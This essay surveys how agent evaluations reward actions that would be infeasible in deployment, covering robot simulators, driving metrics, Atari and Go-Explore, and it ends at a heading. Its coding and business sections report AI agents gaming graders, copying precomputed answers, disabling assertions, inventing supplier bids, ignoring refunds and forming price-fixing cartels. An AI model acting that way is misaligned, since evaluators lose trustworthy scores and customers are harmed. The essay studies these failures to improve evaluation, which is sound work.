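# Rewarding AI agents for actions that would be infeasible outside the evaluation

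## What makes a rewarded action infeasible in deployment

In Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, a virtual robot that runs into a wall can slide along it, but the real robot stops when it touches a wall. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) found that robots trained in the simulator had learned to take shortcuts by sliding.

The same mismatch occurs in tests of AI systems that write software, serve customers, trade shares or run simulated shops. An action that raises the score in the test will be unavailable, or harder to take, in deployment. The value of the score therefore depends on how much of it would remain without that action.

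An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions and observing their results. The environment is whatever it acts on, such as a scanned building, a folder of code, or a mock airline booking system. An action is one move in that environment, such as a step forward, a typed command, an order to buy, or a call to a tool (a function like "cancel booking" that a program offers to the agent). The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has seen so far. For an agent built on a language model, the policy comes from the model plus the surrounding program that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and that program together.

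A grader is the program, model or person that turns a run into a score. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A score can be, for example, the share of tasks passed, a bank balance, or a risk-adjusted return. The evaluation environment is where the agent acts during the scored run, and deployment is the real setting where someone intends to use it.

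### Four kinds of infeasible action

An infeasible action works in the evaluation, but in deployment it would be impossible, unavailable, or prohibited, or would require far more resources.

Wall sliding is physically impossible. Habitat confines the robot to a map of walkable floor instead of simulating its body as a solid object. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) explains that when a forward step would end off the map, the program either rejects the step or moves its endpoint back onto the map, depending on the setting. Moving the endpoint produces the slide. The physical robot also has the "forward" command, so only the resulting movement is unrealistic.

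In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents repair old bugs from real open-source software, so the fixes are already online. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its evaluation logs and found OpenAI's model o3 downloading the newest version of a library and reading how someone else had fixed the problem. This action is unavailable to a programmer with a new bug, because no later version exists yet.

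A deployed agent can physically take prohibited actions, but a law or rule forbids them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs Vending-Bench, where agents operate vending machines for a simulated year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean final balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, another Anthropic model, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other in-house simulations. The model itself described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal". If a simulation has no regulator, court or customer who can sue, the profit from such conduct stays in the agent's balance.

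That leaves actions that are real and permitted but underpriced. Tests of trading agents on market data often assume that every order fills completely, at once, at the closing price. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran twelve trading policies on identical synthetic markets, once with nearly free trading and then with delays, partial fills and orders that moved the price. In the volatile market, the policy that ranked first under nearly free trading dropped to sixth. (The scores sat close together and their error ranges overlapped, so this says more about the fragility of the ranking than about who trades well.)

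Whether an action is feasible depends on the particular deployment. A research assistant can normally search the web, but an agent that a hospital will run on a closed network cannot. An evaluator therefore has to specify where the agent will work before determining which of its actions are infeasible.

### The gap between evaluation and deployment

Robotics researchers had a formal description of this problem before language-model agents existed. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, set it out for reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which an agent improves by collecting rewards. They describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

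- a set of states, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state;
- a reward for each step;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

In practice, the agent usually gets only an observation, such as a camera image or the text a tool returns, rather than the full state.

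Now take two such processes, one for the evaluation and one for deployment, and put the same policy in both. The sim-to-real gap of that policy is

G(policy) = evaluation score − deployment score.

Both scores must use the same measure, applied in the same way, so G can't be calculated by subtracting a customer-satisfaction rating in the field from a pass rate in the laboratory. G also depends on both the policy and the simulator. Moving to a world where walls stop the robot may greatly lower the score of a robot that has learned to slide along them, but it doesn't affect the score of one that never touches a wall.

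*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap between simulation and reality to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards, and extends each from robots to software agents.

Their most detailed example is about observations. Most tests of tool use have English-speaking users. When a user writes in Chinese, the agent often understands the request and picks the right tool, but fills in a parameter in Chinese where the software requires English, and the call fails. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

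An action gap occurs when the test offers clearly distinct tools but the real system has two with the same name, one of which has empty or wrong parameter descriptions. A transition gap typically occurs when a simulated tool always returns a correct response immediately but the real service times out or returns only part of a response. A reward gap occurs when the grader counts only correct answers but the agent's owner also cares about delay and usage fees. The test then doesn't penalize an agent that always calls the expensive tool.

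Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, give rough estimates of how much these sources affect accuracy. They tested 21 models on 199 tool-calling tasks, which they altered in 22 ways. Observation changes (typos and rewordings) lowered accuracy by less than 5%, transition changes such as timeouts by roughly 30%, and reward changes by roughly 40%. The small figure for observation changes probably doesn't generalise, since a change of language has a larger effect on the same kind of agent. The reward changes could equally be called observation changes, because they altered the description of each tool's cost and speed that the agent reads, not the rule for scoring the agent.

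In nearly all of these examples, deployment is messier than the test, and the agent fails because it meets something new. Infeasible actions cause the opposite problem, because the test contains something that deployment lacks. They fit the same four-part scheme, though not one to one. The downloaded bug fix is the clearest case of an action-space mismatch. Wall sliding is a difference in transitions, since the same command leads to a different next state. Price-fixing is mostly a difference in reward, because the simulation adds the profit and never subtracts a fine. Free trading involves differences in both transitions (the order always goes through) and rewards (trading costs nothing).

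### How much of the score depends on the action

The size of G is not enough to tell how much an infeasible action contributed to it. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and 25 of those passes use an infeasible action, such as downloading the fix. The evaluator blocks the downloads and runs the agent again. The agent still passes the 55 tasks it had passed without the download, solves 10 of the 25 another way and fails the other 15, so it scores 65. In deployment, it scores 58 on the same measure.

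80 − 58 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 58), or 22 = 15 + 7

The score dependence, meaning the part of the score that disappears with the action, is 15 points rather than 25 because the agent took the shortcut on 10 tasks without needing it. The other 7 points of the gap have other causes, perhaps timeouts or users who write in Chinese. Closing the shortcut makes the test more accurate by removing the 15 points, but the 7 points need different fixes.

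Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a run that belongs among the 10. The agent, again o3, had to extract certain identifiers from a large service log, which takes about eight tool calls if done properly. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed the file's directory, the same agent solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. That suggests low dependence, but less strongly than it might seem, because the benchmark checks correctness by recomputing results on hidden data, so fabricated answers would have earned little credit anyway.

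Counting suspicious passes in the logs cannot replace the second run. In the worked example, the correct success rate is 65%, but none of the three ways to score the 25 suspicious passes from the logs alone produces it. Scoring them as successes gives 80%, discarding them gives 73% (55 of 75), and scoring them as failures gives 55%.

For real agents, the result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when detected cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400) when those runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.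 Its definition of cheating includes both exploits of the test software and disallowed strategies, so even perfect detection of cheating would group infeasible actions with other behavior.

Dependence can even be negative, meaning that the agent does better under harsher conditions. In Xue's volatile market, a policy built on DeepSeek V4 Pro earned a total return of 5.0% with nearly free trading and 7.6% under the harsher conditions. Xue attributes this to frequent rebalancing, which was already costing money before the harsher conditions suppressed some of those trades. When an action becomes unavailable or more expensive, the agent's later situation changes and so does its behaviour, so subtracting from the old record can't show what the agent would have done.

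### Grader tampering, grading errors and failure to generalise

Several other faults inflate scores or spoil deployments, and people often call them all "cheating" or "reward hacking". *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, draws the most useful distinction. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini did the second on SWE-bench Verified. It was supposed to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a line that halts the program when some condition does not hold), but it disabled the assertion instead. A deployed coding agent could do the same, so the action is feasible, and the fault lies in a grader that accepts bad work.

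An agent that tampers goes further and alters the scoring mechanism itself. Thaman's examples include editing a verifier and rewriting a scoring script. Both kinds of action can involve the same file. Copying from the precomputed answer file is an infeasible action, because no such file will exist in deployment, but overwriting it to match a wrong answer would be tampering.

Sometimes the agent exploits nothing at all. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes airline requests that are impossible on purpose, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Doing nothing is feasible everywhere. The error lies in giving credit for it.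 (Zhu and colleagues themselves file the case under task validity, the requirement that only an agent with the relevant ability can solve a task, and not under outcome validity, the requirement that a passing grade means a finished task.)

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records, has no code to make the changes an agent submits to a patient's record. The agent still receives a message that the change went through, and the grader accepts that message as evidence. Even so, the agent may have done just what a hospital would want.

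Ordinary failure to generalise involves no false credit. An agent that handles English requests well and Chinese ones badly earned its English score with actions it can still take in deployment. Its score falls because deployment conditions are harder. The 7 points in the worked example are a loss of this kind.

The line between infeasible and prohibited actions is not always clear. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as an action that is out of scope for the task or that the rules explicitly disallow. An agent that searches the web for a published solution, against instructions, fits that definition, but the action is also unavailable in deployment, where a new problem has no published solution. The categories also overlap in a telecom tool from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The tool's documentation allows extra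 data only on an active phone line, but the code that should enforce this is switched off, and Bellibatlu and colleagues could add 40 gigabytes to a suspended line. That action would be unavailable at a phone company whose software enforces the rule, but merely prohibited at one that has the rule only in a staff manual.

An action that games the grader can also be prohibited in deployment. On a security benchmark, CAISI saw GPT-4o crash a server by flooding it with random data when the task was to exploit a specific vulnerability. Flooding works on many real servers, so the success was false mainly because the grader checked only for a crash. But a company that hires someone to test its defences may well forbid flooding, which would also make the action infeasible for that job.

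Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification harmless, rather than a defect, exactly when the interface discloses it to the agent. This is a sensible test of whether an agent was misled, but it doesn't establish whether a score will carry over to deployment. Habitat's designers could tell every robot in advance that the simulated walls are slippery, and a policy that relied on sliding would still get stuck in a real corridor.

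## Movements that only a simulator allows

A simulator's physics engine calculates where every object moves next, many times per simulated second. To do this quickly, it uses approximations, especially where objects touch, and these differ considerably between engines. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a manipulation experiment in which the pose error was about three times as large with one contact solver (the code that computes how touching bodies push on each other) as with another.

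Simulated motors are also usually too precise. A virtual robot told to move forward 0.25 metres moves exactly 0.25 metres, which no real robot does. Simulated robots can also hit a wall repeatedly without damage. When Kadian and colleagues tested the same navigation policies in Habitat and on a real robot, they had to cap collisions at 40 per run to protect the machine.

These simplifications do more harm because agents don't move the way their designers imagine. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that designers leave many constraints unwritten because a person would respect them through common sense or physical intuition, but a trained agent is bound only by the code. Reinforcement learning tries variations in behaviour and makes the rewarded ones more frequent, whether or not they would be possible outside the simulator. Over millions of attempts, it can find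 quite obscure movements that only the simulator allows.

The best-known example is a game of hide-and-seek from OpenAI, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Seekers earned a point whenever they could see any hider and lost one otherwise, and hiders earned the reverse. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This "surfing" works because an agent's move command applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it can move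 them both, whereas a person standing on a box can't move it along by pulling at it.

The hiders also made impossible moves. Dharna and colleagues recount that in an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Later, the hiders found that they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the game. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

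Nobody meant to deploy these agents, so no inflated score misled anyone. But an infeasible action can distort the behaviour of agents that never use it. The hiders responded to surfing by locking every box before building a shelter, which is physically possible but mostly a waste of time without surfing.

### Wall sliding in Habitat

Kadian and colleagues explain that sliding on collision, as Habitat's agents did, makes movement smooth for a human at the controls, and that several other navigation simulators and many video games allow it too. Their real robot, a low-cost wheeled LoCoBot, had bump sensors that forced it to stop on contact.

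The task was to reach a point, given as a distance and a direction, in a room the robot had never seen. It could turn 30 degrees left or right, go forward 0.25 metres, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal. Besides the success rate, the researchers used SPL, or success weighted by path length, which also rewards efficiency:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest walkable route, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that always arrives by the shortest route scores 1.

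Habitat calculated pᵢ by adding up the straight-line distances between the robot's positions before and after each command. When a slide carried the robot around the corner of an obstacle, that straight line went through the obstacle.

Suppose the shortest walkable route to a goal is 4.0 metres, around a box. A careful robot gives the box plenty of room and travels 5.0 metres, so its SPL is 4.0/5.0 = 0.80. A second robot drives into the box and slides around two of its corners. At each corner, one forward command moves it 0.15 metres along one face and 0.20 metres along the next, but Habitat counts only the 0.25 metres in a straight line between the two ends. The robot travels 4.2 metres in all, Habitat counts 4.0, and the SPL is 1.00. In the real room, the second robot stops when it first touches the box. If it keeps pressing forward, it never arrives, so its SPL is 0 and the careful robot's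 is still 0.80, the reverse of the simulator's ranking.

To find out how often this happens, Kadian and colleagues built matching real and simulated tests. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre lab in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout into Habitat. They trained nine navigation models on scans of other buildings, combining three kinds of visual input with three training settings. Each model made five journeys per layout, repeated three times, in both the lab and the simulator, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. At about six minutes each, the real runs took 40.5 hours in total, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

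They summarised the agreement with what they call the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If model i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

This is the Pearson correlation. It equals 1 when the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when simulated and real scores have no linear relationship.

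With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a simulation-only competition, the correlation between simulated and real performance (SRCC) was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL, which weights success by path efficiency. Eight of the nine models succeeded on nearly every simulated journey, but their real success rates differed widely. When the models were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between the simulator and the robot.

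The researchers then searched for the simulator settings with the highest SRCC. They tried combinations of sliding (on or off) and eleven levels of actuation noise (random error in how far each command moves the robot). The best combination was sliding off and no noise, which raised SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL and reduced the reversals from 9 to 5. The Challenge settings also had no actuation noise, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding.

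The paper's table of scores also allows an estimate of how much SPL depended on sliding. Averaged over the nine models, SPL in the scanned lab was 0.67 with sliding and 0.52 without, against 0.57 on the real robot. The drop of 0.15 without sliding was larger than the sim-to-real gap of 0.10, so other differences must have been lowering the simulated robot's score. The drop ranged from nothing for one model to 0.36 for another, and this unevenness disrupted the ranking.

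It's less clear how much of this was a learned trick. Six of the nine models had trained with sliding off, and they still lost 0.13 on average when the test no longer allowed it, presumably because sliding also forgives ordinary clumsy collisions. The three that had trained with sliding lost 0.20. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but on the real robot those three averaged an SPL of 0.61, and the other six averaged 0.55. A fairly open room may simply have given them few chances to get stuck. In scans of larger and more cluttered buildings, the loss was 0.27 for the three and 0.17 for the six, though those runs had no real counterpart. (The two groups had also trained with different amounts of actuation noise, so the comparison isn't clean.)

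With only nine models, a correlation of 0.875 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, by the usual approximation. All the real runs took place in one room. The researchers also picked the simulator settings using the same nine pairs of scores on which they reported the improvement, and had no second room or set of models to check it on. The result for noise was surprising because real motors are noisy, and the researchers suspect that their noise model didn't match conditions in the lab. A search for the highest correlation can therefore settle on a setting that is less realistic when taken by itself. The quality of the scan also mattered, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces lowered SRCC by 23%.

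### Later tests on paired simulated and real robots

In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used SRCC on a wider range of tasks. They compared five pre-trained vision models, which turn camera images into inputs for a robot's policy. The tasks were pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle, opening a drawer and navigating to a place shown in a photograph. The real experiments took 110 hours on three kinds of robot.

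For the first four tasks, scores on CortexBench, an existing set of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with the real-robot scores. When the researchers built simulations of their own tasks, the correlation was 0.895 (their introduction gives 0.929). They matched the camera positions and the number of training demonstrations to the real setup. They also evaluated the last saved version of each policy instead of the one that did best in validation, because testing every version on a real robot is impractical.

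Each point in the 0.895 correlation is one vision model on one task, so part of the correlation only reflects that reaching a position is easy and pushing a cube is hard, both in simulation and in reality. Within individual tasks, the published scores give correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.8, each based on five points, which is lower but still good agreement.

More importantly, the two scores in each pair came from different policies, one trained on simulated demonstrations and the other on real ones. They shared only the vision model. When Silwal and colleagues put the simulation-trained policies on the real robots, success fell to zero both at reaching a position (from 80–97%) and at picking up the bottle (from 70–87%). Only the navigation policies transferred well, and one succeeded more often on the real robot (90%) than in simulation (60%). Simulator results can therefore be a good guide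 to choosing a vision model even when they don't predict how a particular trained policy will perform on a real robot.

Since then, researchers have mostly turned to generalist policies, which learn from many kinds of robot data and follow instructions in words. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that simulated and real performance still correlated poorly for the leading generalist policies. Reconstructing the real scenes from scans and giving the policies some additional training on simulated data made the correlation strong. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 in success rate for general manipulation tasks in a copy of a real test booth, but 0.74 once all tasks are included. Both figures come from one policy attempting different tasks, so they measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not which policy is better. On one task, the policy succeeded 100% of the time in reality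 and 80% in simulation, "but in different ways", so similar success rates can come from different movements.

Many of these papers add two measures of ranking, which *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) defines. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks instead of scores. It treats every swap alike, even between two policies that are practically tied. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) accounts for the size of the mistake. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. MMRV is zero when the simulator never gets the order wrong.

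*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tests four learned policies and a language-model agent on a real SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm that costs less than $150 in parts, and on a simulated version of it. The five policies ranked in the same order on both, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of zero. The chance of a random ordering matching exactly is 1 in 120. But the simulator overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

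None of the three measures can detect that kind of error. If four policies succeed 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the time in reality and 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the time in simulation, then Pearson and Spearman are both 1 and MMRV is 0, although every score is 40 points too high. An infeasible action that helps all policies about equally does not show up in a correlation. Sliding in Habitat did, because it helped some models far more than others. The ranking may be enough for a laboratory choosing which of five policies to develop further, but someone deciding whether the best of them is good enough for a warehouse needs to know its actual success rate.

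Simulators can also underestimate success. In *DREAM* (2026), three policies ranked the same in simulation as in reality on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but nearly all the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a high correlation whether to adjust a simulated score up or down. A high correlation in one set-up also may not hold in another. The simulator SIMPLER had earlier ranked real-world policies well, but Hickok cites a 2026 retest, with five policies and 1,115 real runs, in which its ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

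The way these policies were trained is another reason not to take the high correlations as proof that the Habitat problem is solved. Kadian's models practised in the simulator for reward, for 500 million steps each, and could learn its quirks. The policy in *X2Real* learned from demonstrations on real robots, and Hickok's learned policies imitated people steering a simulated arm. Neither kind of training rewards a policy for discovering that a gripper can pass through a cup. I expect agreement would be worse for policies trained for reward in the same simulators, but these studies didn't test that.

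The question matters more now that some simulators are neural networks, which learn from recordings to predict what happens next. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation (2026)* found that policies' scores in such a simulator correlated strongly with their scores in reality on four tasks, though they were slightly higher in the simulator. The policies had also learned from real data. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which doesn't work in the real game. While developers can fix particular bugs in a hand-written engine, as Habitat's could by switching off sliding, a learned simulator can be wrong anywhere its recordings were sparse, and an agent trained for reward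 has an incentive to seek out those situations.

Simulators' simplified treatment of damage has been studied less. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored household robot tasks separately for success and for safety violations such as spilling, tipping and colliding. In simulation, between 6 and 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule, and an evaluator who looked only at success would credit all of them. Tests on a real arm, in scenes that only approximately matched the simulated ones, showed that the simulator was a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

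Estimating a real success rate requires some real runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that most robotics papers rely on only 20 to 40 real trials, and that the gap between simulation and reality rules out rigorous conclusions from simulation alone. Its method combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to produce a confidence interval for real performance. The real trials keep the estimate tied to real performance, and the simulated ones can narrow the interval.

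### Feasibility checks in driving simulators

Paired simulated and real tests are harder to arrange for cars because a failed real run can kill someone. Another approach is to inspect the simulated movements and flag those that no real car could make.

Waymax, a simulator from the driverless-car company Waymo, replays short scenes from recorded traffic and lets an agent take over a vehicle. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to control the vehicle. In "bicycle" control, the agent chooses an acceleration and a steering curvature, and a simple vehicle model works out where the car goes. In "delta" control, the agent directly chooses the change in position and heading. *IGDrivSim* (2024) gives the rule that a car at (x, y, θ) that takes the action (Δx, Δy, Δθ) is next at (x+Δx, y+Δy, θ+Δθ), which would let a car move directly sideways into a parking space.

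The kinematic infeasibility metric detects such jumps. It calculates the acceleration and steering curvature a vehicle would have needed to get from one state to the next, and flags the step if the acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or the curvature exceeds 0.3 per metre (a turning radius of about 3.3 metres). Fu and colleagues set both limits slightly above the largest values in their recordings of real driving.

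For example, a car that speeds up from 10 to 12 metres per second in one 0.1-second step has accelerated at 20 m/s², so the metric flags it. It also flags a car that turns half a radian (about 29 degrees) while moving one metre, because that is a curvature of 0.5 per metre.

Fu and colleagues trained several agents to imitate the recorded drivers. One used delta control with a fixed menu of possible jumps, and the metric flagged at least one step in 66% of its episodes, compared with 0.2% for a similar agent that could choose jumps of any size. The two had nearly the same rates of collision (about 6%) and of leaving the road (about 4%), so the usual safety scores did not reveal that one of them was moving in ways a car can't. The metric flagged no episodes for agents with bicycle control, because the vehicle model cannot produce a violation.

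The check also produces false alarms. It flagged 4.3% of episodes when Waymax replayed the recorded movements of real drivers, which were physically possible. Small errors in the recorded positions are the likely cause, since a few centimetres matter over a tenth of a second. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) applies the same curvature limit to the surrounding traffic and avoids some of these false alarms by setting curvature to zero below 0.6 metres per second, where the estimate becomes unstable. Its violation rate can't be compared with Waymax's because it is a share of individual steps, not episodes. One bad step in an 80-step episode counts as a whole failed episode in Waymax's table but as 1.25% in a count of steps.

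A car can stay within both limits and still do something impossible. If it goes around a bend with a radius of 10 metres at a steady 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it breaks neither limit, because the curvature of its path is 0.1 per metre and its speed isn't changing. But its sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature, or 40 m/s², which is about four times gravity. Ordinary tyres would lose their grip at around one times gravity.

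Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. Early versions took sharp curves at speeds impossible for a real car, so the researchers changed the simulator to keep total acceleration within the available friction. A car that enters a bend too fast now drifts wide, as a real one would. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands, by up to 10% either way, without telling the policy. Policies trained without that variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complicated vehicle dynamics, because they relied on the car responding exactly as it had in training and so steered too much or too little.

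Even a perfect check of a car's movement would miss some infeasible strategies, because they are physically possible but illegal. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane that enters the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

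In other cases, another simulated actor makes the impossible movement. Fu and colleagues trained one agent among simulated cars that brake to avoid hitting anything in front of them. The agent collided in 6.5% of episodes with that traffic, and in 25% when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. Replayed cars can't react, so some of those collisions weren't the agent's fault, but an agent trained among replayed cars collided in only about 9% of episodes in the same test. The first agent had apparently learned to rely on other cars to brake.

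## Free resets, repeated attempts and unlimited thinking time

Most simulators can save their complete state and restore it later without penalty. This reset makes every mistake in the evaluation reversible. Physical equipment can't be reset this way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that real robots need a specially built routine to restore the scene before each trial, and that some experiments can't be reset at all.

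Free resets make several strategies possible. An agent can memorise a sequence of moves that worked and replay it from the same starting point. It can return to a promising position partway through a task and explore from there. It can search a tree of actions by trying several moves from one position, returning after each, and continuing from whichever turned out best. It can also attempt the whole task many times and keep the best result.

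### Memorised Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment tests agents on about 60 games for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same joystick movements led to the same outcome. An agent that had found a good sequence of movements could repeat it without looking at the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm written to exploit games whose outcomes never vary. It stores every sequence of moves it has tried in a branching tree, together with the points earned. Because the same moves always produce the same result, it needs to try a move only once to learn what it yields. The Brute follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an early test, it beat the best learning method of the time on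 45 of 55 games.

The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the emulator executes

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action again with probability ς.

They set ς to 0.25, so a memorised sequence that switches action 20 times has about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of every switch taking effect on time. After the first delay, the game is in a state the sequence was not made for. An agent that reacts to the screen can usually correct for the delay.

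They trained the Brute and two ordinary learning methods on five games, with and without sticky actions. One of the two was DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
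| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Each algorithm learned afresh under the new rule, so the drop in its score is a fair measure of how much that score depended on the old one. On Asterix, the Brute lost 96% of its score and DQN lost 11%. Under the old rule, the Brute had beaten DQN on only two of the five games, but on those two, memorisation had reversed the ranking.

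An older remedy made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. Machado and colleagues found this too weak, because everything after the start remains predictable and methods like the Brute still do well. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a reinforcement learning software framework, made sticky actions the default. In its tests, sticky actions typically lowered scores, but Rainbow, a successor to DQN, still outperformed DQN.

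### The dispute over Go-Explore

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are Atari games in which an agent can play for a long time without earning any points, so random trial and error rarely gives it anything to learn from. In November 2018, Lehman, Clune and Stanley announced far higher scores on both games in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each. It picks a situation, returns to it by loading a saved state of the emulator, makes random moves from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. By loading saved states, it solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than it would have by replaying the routes. A neural network then learned to play the game by imitating the best routes, and averaged 35,410 points, against a previous record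 of 11,347. A version that also received game-specific information, such as the player's position and the keys held, averaged 469,209.

The announcement drew many responses, and the researchers addressed the main issue, randomness, in two updates that December. They had tested their networks with an older remedy, random waiting at the start, and wrote that they had not known the field was moving to sticky actions. Under sticky actions, the two existing networks scored 19,540 and 72,543. When the researchers also added sticky actions to the imitation phase, the plain version averaged 33,836 and the version with game-specific information averaged 281,264. These averages were about 4% and 40% below the original scores, though the researchers thought more training could raise the new scores a little.

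Lehman and colleagues defended the use of saved states by arguing that developers often have a simulator, and that if the finished policy copes with randomness, how it was trained should not matter. They conceded that some agents must learn directly in the real world, and suggested separate benchmarks for the two situations.

Their argument holds for the score of the finished network, which never loads a saved state during a scored game, but not for a comparison of learning methods. A rival algorithm that had to play its way back to each situation was solving a harder problem, and a laboratory that needs to train a robot without a simulator would learn little from Go-Explore's lead. The disagreement was largely about whether the benchmark was supposed to measure finished networks or learning methods.

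*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) then introduced a version that returns to earlier situations by acting instead of restoring saved states. It trains a policy to follow the best known route to a chosen situation, and it handles randomness throughout training. With game-specific information, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. Both scores exceed the human averages of 4,753 and 6,463, so the method works without restored states. The version that restores states had by then reached 1,731,645 and 102,571. Not all of that difference comes from restoring states, because the two versions also train their networks differently, and the acting version was still improving when its training ended.

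### Tree search on websites

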